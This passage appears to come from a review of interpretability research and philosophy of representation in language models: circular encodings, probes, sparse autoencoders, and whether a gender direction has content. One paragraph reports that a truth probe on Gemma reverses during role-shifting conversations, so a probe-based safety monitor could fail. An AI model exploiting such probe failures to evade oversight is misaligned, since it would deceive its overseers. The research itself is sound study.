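The addition does use circles, but they represent numbers. On one circle, numbers with the same last digit, such as 4 and 14, have the same position. Another separates odd numbers from even ones. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18 that carry out much of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

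These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, since Llama could get the starting month from the calendar circle and then use a general method of adding. But they are a reason not to infer a method of calculation from a shape, because Llama seems to count days another way even though the circle is well suited to it. The researchers studied only one model in this detail, and only questions that count forward.

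### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues found that, on the circle of days, "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and concluded that the model represents seven separate days.

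They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the days and moved an early activation along it in equal steps. The later layers hardly responded to steps near a day but responded strongly to steps between two days, as if the model were switching from one to the other. The manifold-steering experiments in the previous section had produced smooth changes, but the interventions were made close to the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the differences.

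Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the curve, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far. With prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving Wednesday halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same size off the curve, in the direction from early to late, changed it by one to two hours. So Llama seems to represent time of day, but not along this curve.

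The gaps don't represent uncertainty about the day either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. When the two days were equally likely, the activation was 21–27% closer to the centre than when the day was certain.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how reliably a weak response identifies natural activations. They also acknowledge that weekdays are an easy case because there are only seven. A continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

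### Storing a sequence by size

Even a circle fits into a flat two-dimensional slice of latent space. Csordás and colleagues found an encoding that direction-based methods handle much worse. They trained small recurrent networks to read up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order. After the last symbol, a network has only its running summary to work from, a list of between 48 and 1,024 numbers, depending on the network. All the networks learned the task, and even the smallest repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

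The smallest networks give each symbol the same direction wherever it occurs and use the size of the vector to record the symbol's position. The obvious alternative is to reserve a separate part of the summary for each position, but nine positions and 30 symbols make 270 combinations, which is a lot for 48 or 64 numbers.

For an invented example with two symbols, let *a* be (1, 0) and *b* be (0, 1), and make each position a tenth as large as the one before. The sequence *a b a* is then

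(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

The largest contribution comes from *a*, so the network writes *a* and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), where *b* is largest. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), which is the final *a*. Csordás and colleagues call this an "onion representation", because the network has to remove the outer layers to reach the inner ones. The third symbol has no direction of its own, because the first number mixes the first and third positions.

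To test this, the researchers replaced one symbol in the summary with another and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The table shows how often the replacement worked under three assumptions about how the network stores the symbols.

| Numbers in the summary | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
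| A subspace for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Position stored by size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

A subspace is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The search for subspaces worked on equally small networks trained to write the sequence without seeing their own previous output, so the search method is unlikely to be the reason it failed here.

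Ordinary probes, including flexible ones, also failed to recover the whole sequence from the 64-number summaries, although the network could. So a failed probe is poor evidence that information is missing.

This is a clear counterexample to the strong claim if that claim is meant to hold for all neural networks. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the networks were tiny and the encoding suits only a memory that is read in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues suggest that large language models may be under similar pressure, because they have to fit an enormous number of features into comparatively few dimensions, but they did not test this.

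### Does a direction keep its place as the context changes?

Even when a concept has a direction, that direction may work only in the contexts where researchers found it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of the real answer. After a few exchanges, the probe scored the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

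The probe may have learned to recognise which answer the model was supposed to give. So the researchers trained a new one that had to identify the true answers both with and without the opposite-day instruction. They tested it on a published conversation about whether an AI system is conscious, replayed as if Gemma had taken part. The probe still rated general questions correctly, but its ratings reversed for questions about AI consciousness, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). A conversation about chakras, in which the model ends up describing itself as a god, had the same effect. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as the probe could reliably separate true from false, and continued through the later layers.

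The true answer to the question about qualia is more debatable than whether a language model is a god. Since the general questions kept their places, the direction had not reversed during these conversations, but particular answers had moved along it. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts to its role in the conversation. If so, the direction may reflect what is true within that role. They also report that steering along a direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A safety monitor that treats a high score as a sign of truth could therefore fail in the kind of conversation it is meant to catch.

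The same context also moves different words in different directions. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in five others, including one about the feelings a word evokes. If an emotional context only added an "emotion vector", every word would move in the same direction. On their measure of spread, the movements typically differed from the average direction by about 38 to 50 degrees. With no shared direction, the difference would be about 90 degrees, so an average vector captures part of the context's effect but misses much of it.

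The movements follow some patterns. Abstract words vary more in direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning move less, though both correlations are modest. Hu and colleagues also used one model to predict movements in another, and did better than chance. To predict how context would move a word in the second model, they averaged that model's movements for other words, giving most weight to those that had moved similarly to the word in the first model. The relations among words and their movements can therefore be fairly stable even if no single vector is.

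The weekdays are an encouraging case for difference vectors. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts from web pages that ended in a day of the week and swapped in each of the other six days. Changing the excerpt moved the circle of weekdays but hardly rotated it. If a context shifts *Saturday* and *Sunday* by the same amount, the shift cancels when we subtract one from the other. The same would be true of *king* and *queen* if context shifts them equally.

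### Overlapping features and lists of different lengths

The strong claim is most useful if features are separate items that researchers can list, label and adjust one at a time. Ordinary descriptive concepts overlap too much for this. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) computed 32 directions, such as *ugly* to *beautiful* and *hard* to *soft*, in two Llama models. Three dimensions accounted for over 45% of the variation among these directions in the smaller model and over 33% in the larger. If the directions had all been at right angles, three dimensions would have accounted for about 9%.

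The overlaps resembled those in a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated words on the same scales. They also affected the models' answers. Steering a word like *piano* towards *beautiful* tends to shift the model's answers about it towards *soft* as well, and these side effects were generally larger for pairs of directions with a higher cosine similarity. Kozlowski and Boutyline found weaker side effects in the larger model, but steering also had less effect on the intended scale.

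The directions an autoencoder learns also depend on how many it has room for. A larger autoencoder trained on the same activations may replace one general direction with several specific ones, which researchers call "feature splitting". For example, directions for greyhounds, terriers and other breeds might replace a single direction for dogs.

The autoencoder's training objective can encourage such splits even if the model uses the general feature. A model might represent 50 roles, such as monarch and actor, and two genders by adding a role direction to a gender direction. A list of 52 directions would describe this model completely, but each activation would need two of them, such as *monarch* and *female*. With a list of 100 directions, including *queen*, *king*, *actress* and *actor*, each activation would need only one. An autoencoder with room for 100 directions may learn the longer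 list, because training penalises active directions. The two gender directions would then be missing from the list, although the model still used them.

The day circle has the same problem. Two directions are enough to define its plane, but nearly every day would need both. Engels and colleagues argue that an autoencoder will therefore tend to learn many directions in the plane, each for a part of the circle. Someone reading the list of directions would see separate entries for Saturday and Sunday and could easily miss that the days form a circle. A long enough list could have one direction for each training example, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining anything about them.

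So probably no single list of features is correct for every purpose, just as neither *dog* nor *greyhound* is always the correct word. But some lists explain a particular behavior better than others. If changing one gender number changes the pronoun in the same way for all 50 roles, the list of 52 features describes how the model chooses pronouns better than the list of 100, whichever list an autoencoder finds.

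### Widening "direction" to a subspace or a region

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis can accept circles if they drop the requirement that each feature be one-dimensional. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this wider sense, because each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. On this view, the model represents each concept in its own subspace of latent space and adds it to everything else it represents, but the concept may form any shape within that subspace. The many-dimensional hierarchies that Sakata and colleagues found would also count as linear in this sense.

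Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, keeps one direction for each attribute but treats most concepts as regions. A bird might be anything that lies far enough along the directions for having feathers, laying eggs and being able to fly. Eagles must also lie far enough along the direction for being able to hunt, so the eagle region is inside the bird region. This explains naturally how categories nest, which is awkward to explain if each category is a single direction. An ostrich, which can't fly, would be outside the bird region if the boundaries were sharp, but Xiong allows membership by degrees.

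Xiong proves that attribute directions with cutoffs produce an orderly system of broader and narrower concepts. But any table that records which things have which attributes produces such a system, so the proof alone doesn't show anything special about language models. Evidence about the models has to come from testing whether the directions sort real words correctly. Xiong reports supporting results from five domains of WordNet, using attributes supplied by another language model.

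The onion encoding doesn't fit even the wider version, because all nine positions share one subspace. To include it, we would have to count as a representation anything that a function, however complicated, can extract from the activations.

### What happens if any mapping is allowed

That last step makes the claim almost empty. Researchers often explain a network by matching it to an algorithm, a procedure with named intermediate steps such as "find the person's gender, then choose the pronoun". They look for a mapping, usually linear, from the network's activations to those steps, and test it by swapping activations between inputs. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a restriction such as linearity, researchers can match any neural network to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions.

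One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. If every text about a sister or a brother produces its own activation, a sufficiently complicated mapping can match each activation to a gender, even if the network never computed the gender. Another assumption is, roughly, that some activation exists for every output the network might have to give. When the algorithm requires the pronoun to change from *she* to *he*, the mapping can select an activation that happens to produce *he*. The swap then succeeds because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm.

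Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences like "When Ann and Tom left, Ann gave the keys to" with the right name. The untrained models could not do the task, but with flexible mappings every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. The method also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not solve the task.

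Allowing only linear mappings prevents this, but it assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, which is the point in dispute. Researchers who drop the restriction can detect circles and onions but may also detect algorithms that the model does not implement. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping to allow.

The onion experiment used a compromise, a nonlinear mapping with a definite form in which the size of a symbol's vector depends on its position. The mapping could not match just anything, since accuracy fell to 21% when the researchers fixed two of the numbers that control this dependence. But it also worked on 94% of replacements in the largest networks, which store each position in its own subspace. Its success in the smallest networks is therefore good evidence mainly because the linear mappings failed there.

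Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect match. We may therefore learn something about a network from how simple a mapping can be, even when we can't from the fact that a mapping exists. If swapping positions along one straight line changes *she* to *he*, that is better evidence about how a model handles gender than a perfect score from an unrestricted mapping, because an unrestricted mapping could also score perfectly on an untrained network.

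## What would make a direction mean gender, rather than merely go along with gendered words?

Even if every test for use shows that a model relies on man − woman to choose pronouns, we still don't know what the direction represents. It could represent whether the person under discussion is female, whether a word is feminine, or which pronoun usually accompanies a word. These nearly always go together in ordinary text, so separating them takes unusual examples. The last column of the table assumes training text in which most nurses are women.

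| Word and context | Is the person female? | Is the word feminine? | Does the word usually go with *she*? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cousin*, in "My cousin gave birth last week" | Yes | No | No |
| *queen*, in an article about chess | No | Yes | No |
| *nurse*, in "My brother is a nurse" | No | No | Yes |

If a model places all three words on the female side of the line, which placements are correct depends on what the direction represents. Only *cousin* is correct if it represents female people, only *queen* if it represents feminine words, and only *nurse* if it represents the usual pronoun. The activations are the same in each case, so we can't tell from them alone which placements are wrong. A theory of content is meant to explain why an internal state is about one thing rather than another, and therefore when the state is mistaken.

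In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how a language model's vectors could refer to anything in the world, independently of how people interpret them, when the model only computes vectors from other vectors. Stevan Harnad raised the same problem in 1990 for programs that manipulate symbols. He compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more unknown words.

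Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that these representations have the same problem. If the word *dog* gets its meaning from a stored image of a dog, something still has to make the image about dogs. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with them that the connection that matters is to things in the world, but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

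### Carrying information about women

On the simplest theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire. *Representation in large language models* uses the standard measure, mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. For gender and the side of the line on which an activation falls, it is

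information = H(gender) − H(gender, given the side)

Entropy, written H, measures how evenly probability is spread over the possibilities. If half the people in some texts are women, the entropy of gender is 1 bit. If each side of the line indicates the right gender 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so knowing the side provides about 0.53 bits of information about gender. If a probe is accurate on new sentences, that is good evidence that this condition holds.

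But the same activations carry information about many other things. If the side of the line an activation falls on also predicts the next pronoun correctly 95% of the time, it carries about 0.71 bits about the pronoun, which is more than it carries about the person. It doesn't help to say that a state represents whatever it carries the most information about. The text the model has read determines the activation, so the activation carries at least as much information about the text as about anything else, and every state would represent the exact words of the prompt.

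Error is also hard to explain on this theory. Suppose activations shift to the female side for both women and nurses. The female side then reliably indicates "a woman or a nurse", so by this theory it is no mistake to place a male nurse there. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

*Representation in large language models* therefore also requires that the system be able to use the information, that doing so enable robust behavior related to the thing represented, and that the state help cause that behavior. Behavior is robust if it survives small changes in circumstances, as when a model still uses the right pronoun after someone rephrases the sentence. These conditions exclude many irrelevant contents. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but a traveller's use of the map has nothing to do with ink. The conditions still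 leave open whether the direction represents the person or the pronoun, because choosing *she* is behavior related to both. The paper takes no position on whether models represent the world or only text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model trained on text can have information about women through an indirect connection. People deal with women and write about them, and the model learns from what they write. Humans rely on such chains too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but what they say about it is still about uranium.

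Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, briefly considers this proposal but sees a significant obstacle. People often write about things that are absent, long past or invented, so the word *coconut* is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. *She* is also poor evidence of an actual woman, since it may refer to a character in a novel. The comparison with uranium also has a weak point, because someone who reads about uranium can already connect other words, such as *metal* and *heavy*, with things they have seen and lifted. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on other people's words.

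### What training kept, and why

A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise. Only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so biologists can call pumping its function and say that a heart that stops pumping has failed. Selection-based theories treat internal states the same way. Williams gives the example of frogs, which snap at small black flying things. This habit evolved because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches something small, black and inedible has made a mistake.

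Coelho Mollo and Millière use a theory of this kind, on which a state represents something in the world if it carries information about that thing and evolution, learning or training has kept the state because carrying that information was useful. On this theory, man − woman represents female people if training kept it because it indicated who was female, but represents something about words if training kept it because it predicted nearby words. The second description fits word2vec much better, since its training rewarded only predicting neighbouring words. A position on the female side would then be correct for *nurse* if feminine words often appear near it.

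Language models also learn mainly by predicting words. But Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish this immediate function from further functions that a model may serve by predicting words, such as describing the world accurately. They think the case is clearest for chatbots trained further on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores are used as a reward in training the chatbot. If the raters prefer accurate answers, the training favours internal states that help to produce them. So if raters mark down answers that call a male nurse *she*, the training may keep or adjust the gender direction because of what it indicates about people.

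To show that a direction means gender, researchers would have to examine the training as well as the finished model. For example, they could train two copies of a model on the same conversations, but have the raters of one copy ignore mistakes about people's gender. If male nurses moved to the male side of the direction only in the other copy, that would be evidence that accuracy about people had shaped the direction. Knowing that a chatbot had some preference training is not enough, because the direction could have survived that training unchanged for unrelated reasons.

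Grindrod objected in 2024 that such training is fairly marginal, and that it would be odd if it determined whether a model has content, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content is separate from performing impressively, since a simple organism can have states with content and a system with impressive output may have none. This seems right, but the raters see only text and can be wrong. If they assume that a surgeon named Robin is a man, the training will reward the same assumption in the model. Perhaps the direction then has the function of tracking what raters believe about people's gender. Those beliefs will be wrong less often if the raters check the facts.

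Whether prediction alone can be enough is more controversial. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can, at least in limited domains, and cite Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of Othello games. It has directions for whether a square is empty, belongs to the player about to move, or belongs to the opponent. Since the rules strictly limit which moves can follow, keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict the next one. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is much messier. But a story about two sisters and a brother is a little like a game, because keeping track of who is who makes the pronouns easier to predict.

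But a model can correctly predict the next word in a text even when that word is false. Suppose that a woman publishes novels under a man's name and every reviewer calls her *he*. Training on the reviews rewards a model for predicting *he*, and the fact that the novelist is a woman has no effect on the training. Williams makes the same point by imagining that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone hears about it. "Warsaw" would then be a false answer to the question of what Poland's capital is, but it would still be the most likely next word. He concludes that the overall task of a model trained only on prediction is to produce likely text, whereas preference training can give a model the task of producing true answers.

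A purely predictive model could still represent the world at some intermediate step. Williams imagines a model continuing a text in the voice of someone bad at geography. To name a capital, it might start with the correct one and then change it to a plausible mistake. Similarly, a model might represent that a nurse is a man but predict *she* because the narrator hasn't met him yet and assumes the nurse is a woman.

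The most serious objection to selection-based theories is that they imply two identical networks could differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a network whose random starting numbers happen to match exactly the numbers in a fully trained chatbot. The two would give the same answers, and every probe, ablation and steering experiment would have the same result in both. Yet on their theory, the accidental network's states aren't about anything, even those identical to the trained network's states about women.

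They accept this consequence. They argue that without a history of selection, nothing makes some of the accidental network's answers successes and others failures, although even brief further training would begin to give its states functions. People who want content to explain what a model does will find this hard to accept, since the same numbers produce the same behavior in both networks. Their view also means that experiments on a finished model can't settle what its gender direction represents unless they are combined with facts about how the model came to be that way.

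On this theory, training on photographs of women does not automatically produce states about women, because a model could learn only patterns among pixels, just as it could learn only patterns among words. Connecting a language model to a robot body does not help either if a separate system controls the movement. Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer robot models more interesting, because their training selects internal states that help them choose actions with the intended effects.

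### Internal maps

A street map represents a town partly because the arrangement of lines on the paper matches the arrangement of streets. Structural theories explain some mental representations in a similar way. They require that internal states can be paired with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The matching relations can be of different kinds, as in a rat's hippocampus, where certain cells are each most active in one place. Cells for neighbouring places have strong connections, so the strength of a connection corresponds to how close the places are. In some models of how rats plan routes, the brain uses this correspondence to find a short way to a goal.

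Such matches are easy to find. If we list five words by their position along any direction in latent space, we can find five people whose heights come in the same order. Williams points out that the distances among some activity patterns in a frog's brain could happen to match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. The patterns would not represent the asteroids, because the match would have nothing to do with what the frog does.

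Structural theories therefore usually require exploitation, meaning that the system uses the match in a way that explains its success at a task. Williams divides this requirement into two parts. The first, causal sensitivity, requires later processing to respond to the system's internal relations. Slight differences in colour between neurons would fail this requirement even if they matched some pattern in the world, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of neurons. The second, success relevance, requires the system to do better at its task because its internal relations match those particular things in the world, and worse when they match less well.

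Error is easy to explain on this account. If an internal map places Sydney closer to Berlin than to Melbourne, the map is wrong about those distances, and we can expect mistakes from a system that relies on it.

### Colours, places and dates

The best-known candidates for such maps in language models concern colour, space and time. Abdou and colleagues (2021), whose work Williams discusses, gave colour words to three language models trained only on text (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA). They compared the models' activations with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional system in which distance reflects how different two colours look. If violet looks more like turquoise than like olive, for instance, the activations for *violet* should be more similar to those for *turquoise* than to those for *olive*. Using two methods of analysis, they found a statistically significant but modest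 correspondence.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-2 and Pythia. When a prompt mentioned a landmark or an event, the probes could predict the landmark's location or the event's date. Along some directions, the order of events matched their order in time, and there was a similar correspondence for locations.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study that found precise linear mappings between the latent spaces of 12 language models trained only on text and 14 models trained only on images. They also describe Patel and Pavlick (2022), who gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their red, green and blue values, such as 255, 0 and 0 for red, and asked for the values of other colours. GPT-3 did well. This is better evidence of use than a probe, because GPT-3 itself had to produce the numbers. The examples in the prompt also give it a task in which success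 depends on the actual colours, but only for as long as the prompt lasts.

These correspondences are probably not coincidences, but patterns in text could explain them. *Red* and *orange* probably occur together more often than *red* and *green*, so those patterns may match the arrangement of colours. A model that relied only on the patterns would then match that arrangement as a side effect. Similarly, a line that sorts words by how often they occur near *she* will also sort most people correctly by gender.

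Williams proposes separating these explanations by changing how well the activations match each structure and measuring which change affects the model's success more. This requires cases where the world and the text differ. For example, Australia's capital is Canberra, but *Australia* probably occurs more often with *Sydney*. If a model relies on the real relation between countries and capitals, strengthening the match to that relation should help it more than strengthening the match to word patterns.

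An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to performing half of this test. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. When a prompt mentioned a city, they moved the activation towards or away from the one the probe associated with the city's real coordinates. Moving it away made the models considerably worse at naming the country the city is in, while moving it closer helped much less, perhaps because the models were already near their best.

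The result is good evidence that these models use something closely related to location. But Williams points out that Chen and colleagues did not compare this result with the effect of matching the text better or worse. They also counted true answers as successes, although both models had learned only from prediction. By Williams's standard, such a model succeeds when it gives a likely answer, whether or not that answer is true.

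For gender, researchers could run the full comparison on people whom texts tend to describe misleadingly, such as male nurses or the novelist with the pen name. But the test reveals little about an attribute with only two values. If a push along the direction changes *she* to *he* for a male nurse, the pronoun becomes correct whether the direction represents the man's gender or only the pronoun. Colours and cities are easier to test because an internal map can get many distances between them right or wrong.

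*Representation in large language models* also disputes the link between representation and success. Someone who uses an accurate map of Toronto with a reversed compass will reliably get lost, but is still using a map of Toronto. The paper therefore requires only that a representation enable robust behavior, even if that behavior is robust failure. A defender of the link could answer that the map had guided people correctly before, and that this past success gave it its content. But that answer depends on history again, so an accidental duplicate of the map would raise the same problem as the accidental network.

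### Who does the subtraction?

The term "man − woman" is ambiguous about the vehicle, meaning the thing that does the representing. The vehicle could be the position of one activation along a line, or a relation between two vectors, one for *man* and one for *woman*. Researchers obtain the relation by subtracting one vector from the other, but the network may never perform that subtraction.

In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory argues that a relation between vectors represents a relation between things only if some operation in the network uses it. On this view, a model might represent a person's gender by a position along the line even though the difference between *man* and *woman* represents nothing in that model. The recurrent network that produced the original *king* and *queen* result seems to be such a case because, as Mallory observes, a network of this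 type has no operation for computing the relation between two word vectors.

Most current language models compare activations in their attention heads, the parts that draw in information from earlier words. The heads transform the activations and then compute dot products between them. To simplify, this example skips the transformation. Suppose that the second number tracks gender, with *she* at (0, −1), *sister* at (2, −1.10) and *brother* at (2, 1.10). The dot product of *she* with *sister* is 1.10, and with *brother* it is −1.10. Attention gives each word a weight proportional to e raised to its dot product with *she*, so *sister* gets about nine times as much weight as *brother*. The network is therefore responding to a relation between activations, whether they match in gender, and this relation could represent that two words concern the same person.

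Mallory concludes that a language model probably has several kinds of vehicle. Directions in latent space can have content, and so can the distances that attention heads compute. We should also distinguish what a network stores permanently in its weights from the activations it produces while processing a text. So the question "Where does the model represent gender?" may have more than one correct answer.

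The vehicles can also differ in format, meaning how their arrangement relates to what they represent. A word's index number in a model is only a label, since words with neighbouring numbers need not have anything in common. In an analogue format, small differences between vehicles correspond to small differences in content, so a little noise causes only a little error. Mallory counts a format as structural only if the network also computes with the relations between the vehicles. Even if activations in a latent space can vary along thousands of dimensions, we know little about its format until we know which of those variations affect later operations.

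The country-to-capital vector that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 is a promising example. Williams speculates that a model might compute the step from *France* to *Paris* and apply it to *Poland*, in which case the step itself would matter to the model's later processing. But a model can add a vector without computing the difference between two others. To show that man − woman is more than a researcher's calculation, we would need to find a part of the model whose output depends on comparing the two.

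### The part that a direction plays in inference

In functional-role theories, what a state represents depends on what leads to it and what it leads to. Inferential role semantics applies this idea to language: a word's meaning is the role it plays in inferences. *Larger* means what it does because of the comparisons people can draw from it. A direction would represent being female if it had the right place in such a pattern. For example, "my sister" should lead to the direction, and the direction together with "has a child" should lead to *mother* and not *father*.

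This theory is easier to test than the ones that depend on history. Researchers can move an activation along the direction and check many consequences. If only the model's pronouns change, the direction acts as a pronoun pattern. If the move also changes the model's output about whether the person could be the child's mother, whether she might be pregnant, and whether a French translation needs *amie*, then "female" describes the direction much better. This test works even for an attribute with two values, because it checks what follows from the attribute rather than counting correct pronouns.

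It is less clear what would count as an error. If a model always goes from *nurse* to the female side, that step is part of the direction's actual role, so the theory gives no reason to call it a mistake. One answer is to look for conflicts between steps. In "My brother is a nurse", the step from *brother* to male conflicts with the step from *nurse* to *she*, and the model can't be right about both. But this method would not reveal mistakes that were all consistent with one another.

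The main objection is that roles connect states only with other states, so the network is in the same situation as the person with the Chinese dictionary. Suppose a complicated board game has two kinds of pieces, and its rules have the same form as everything texts say about men and women. A network trained on records of the game could have a direction with the same role, but that direction would not be about women. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that roles may be enough for words like *and*, whose meaning is entirely what they do in reasoning. *Woman* isn't such a word. Piantadosi and Hill, who think that meaning arises from relations among internal states, can reply that roles still capture much of a word's meaning, even if they don't determine what it refers to.

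### Interpreters and appropriate text

All these theories assume that causes, histories, structures or roles can make a state be about something, a property philosophers call "intentionality". A reader's comment below the blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière rejects this, arguing that no causal description can capture intentionality. A thermometer's reading goes along with the temperature, but the thermometer understands nothing about temperature, and the commenter thinks that more complicated causes would not change this. On this view, the content comes from people, who write the training text, choose the training goals and interpret the answers, so man − woman would be about women only because people give it that meaning, as they do with ink marks.

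Part of this objection doesn't apply to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who explicitly don't claim that models understand anything. They claim that some internal states have content, and they attribute content even to very simple organisms. The commenter is right, though, that they apply theories of this kind from philosophy without first defending them. A second commenter gives what may be the best reply: our brains consist of chemicals and electrical signals, so if causal relations can never produce content, we also have to explain how brains have any. Interpretation by people can't be the whole explanation, because interpreting something already requires states with content.

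The second commenter also asks how a language model differs from a controller that keeps a machine at a set speed. Engineers choose the controller's internal settings because those settings lead to successful behavior. A defender of the selection-based theory may therefore have to accept that the controller has some very simple content. Accepting this isn't absurd, but it makes the conclusion about language models less exciting than it first appears.

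Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, uses a different argument to reach a sceptical conclusion. He compares language models with scientific models and maps, which people use to learn about something else. On the view he favours, what these represent depends on norms for their proper use. Someone who finds their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing the map, which still represents Lisbon. Ruyant argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by choosing and cleaning the training data and then training the model to behave as a helpful assistant. When a model completes "Venus is a" with *planet*, its output represents the English word, which may in turn represent a kind of object in space. On this view, people who treat the output as a direct description of the world are misusing the model.

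For gender, this suggests that the direction represents a feature of appropriate text. Mistakes would still be possible, because a text that calls the brother *she* is inappropriate if the chatbot's makers want it to be accurate.

One of Ruyant's reasons is that models divide text into units that may be only parts of words. LLaMA-2, for example, splits *princess* into "prin" and "cess", which don't stand for parts of a princess. This is a reasonable point about the units of input and output, but it is weaker against activations, since later layers can combine information from both halves.

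He also addresses a different question, what the whole model represents for the people who use it, whereas the other theories address what an internal state represents in the model's own processing. Both answers could be correct. A chatbot might represent appropriate text for its users and also contain a state that represents, for its own computations, whether somebody is female.

### Contents without a human name

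The possible contents discussed so far are easy to name. In their later post, Coelho Mollo and Millière consider the possibility that a model's internal states have content that matches a human concept only partly or not at all. Models learn from human writing, but their training rewards different things from those that shaped human thought. A model may therefore track features that are useful for prediction but that people have never had a reason to group together.

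The direction from *man* to *woman* could represent something that no English word means. In word2vec, the words *waitress*, *sewing* and *male* are all on its female side. A direction in a language model might group women, ships, nurses and the topics that writers associate with them, because all of these change which words are likely to come next. "Female" would be a convenient label for the direction's clearest cases, much as "the Golden Gate Bridge" is for the feature in Claude.

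If so, the three words in the table, *cousin*, *queen* and *nurse*, could all be correctly placed on the female side, because they may all belong to the category the model actually uses, even though none of the three human labels fits them all. But we could explain away every apparent mistake like this. If we define the direction's content as whatever the model puts on the female side, the model can never be wrong, and the disjunction problem returns.

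Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a good theory of content for neural networks, even if it differs from theories for animals, should, among other things, separate content from mere correlation, explain error, and help predict what happens when researchers change an internal state. The last requirement gives a way to compare labels for a direction. Researchers could write down in advance what "female" and a broader category each imply about untested sentences, such as one about a male ship's captain. If moving *ship* along the direction changes only its pronoun, while moving *captain* also changes whether he could be somebody's father, a single label is probably too simple for what the direction does.

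## Is a direction that represents gender a concept of gender?

Even if further tests favour the simple label, and one side of the line in some language model represents being female, the model may still not have the concept of being female. A fuel gauge represents how much petrol is in the tank, but nobody thinks that the car has a concept of petrol.

Philosophers and psychologists disagree about what a concept requires beyond representing something. On most accounts, someone who has a concept can do some of the following: sort cases with it, recognise one thing under many descriptions, draw conclusions from it, combine it with other concepts, and sometimes apply it wrongly. The gender direction can be used to sort cases well, but there is much less evidence about the other abilities.

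### Sorting cases and keeping track

In word2vec, the gender direction sorted most words correctly, but it put *sewing* on the same side as *waitress*, so it sorts by something broader than being female.

A few sorting mistakes don't show that a concept is missing. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) points out that someone who mistakes a cat for a skunk may still have the concept of a cat. In the paper's study, 150 crowd workers learned 18 invented classes of pictures, and the majority answer was right only 63% of the time. People kept confusing two classes that differed in whether the edges were clean or fuzzy, because they couldn't easily see the difference. The mistake with *sewing* is harder to excuse this way, because the word isn't hard to perceive.

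According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a concept lets whoever has it keep track of the same thing when it turns up in different forms. Beckmann and Queloz apply her idea to features in language models. Their main example is the Golden Gate Bridge feature, but they also describe a feature for eyes that is active for descriptions of eyes in several languages, the colon in the typed face ":)", and lines of code that draw eyes.

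A gender direction would pass a similar test if "my sister", "the mother of two" and "the patient, who gave birth in May" were all on its female side. Ideally, the same would be true in Turkish, which has one pronoun for *he* and *she*. The evidence from LLaMA-2 is much more limited, since it comes from single words and a few sentence openings.

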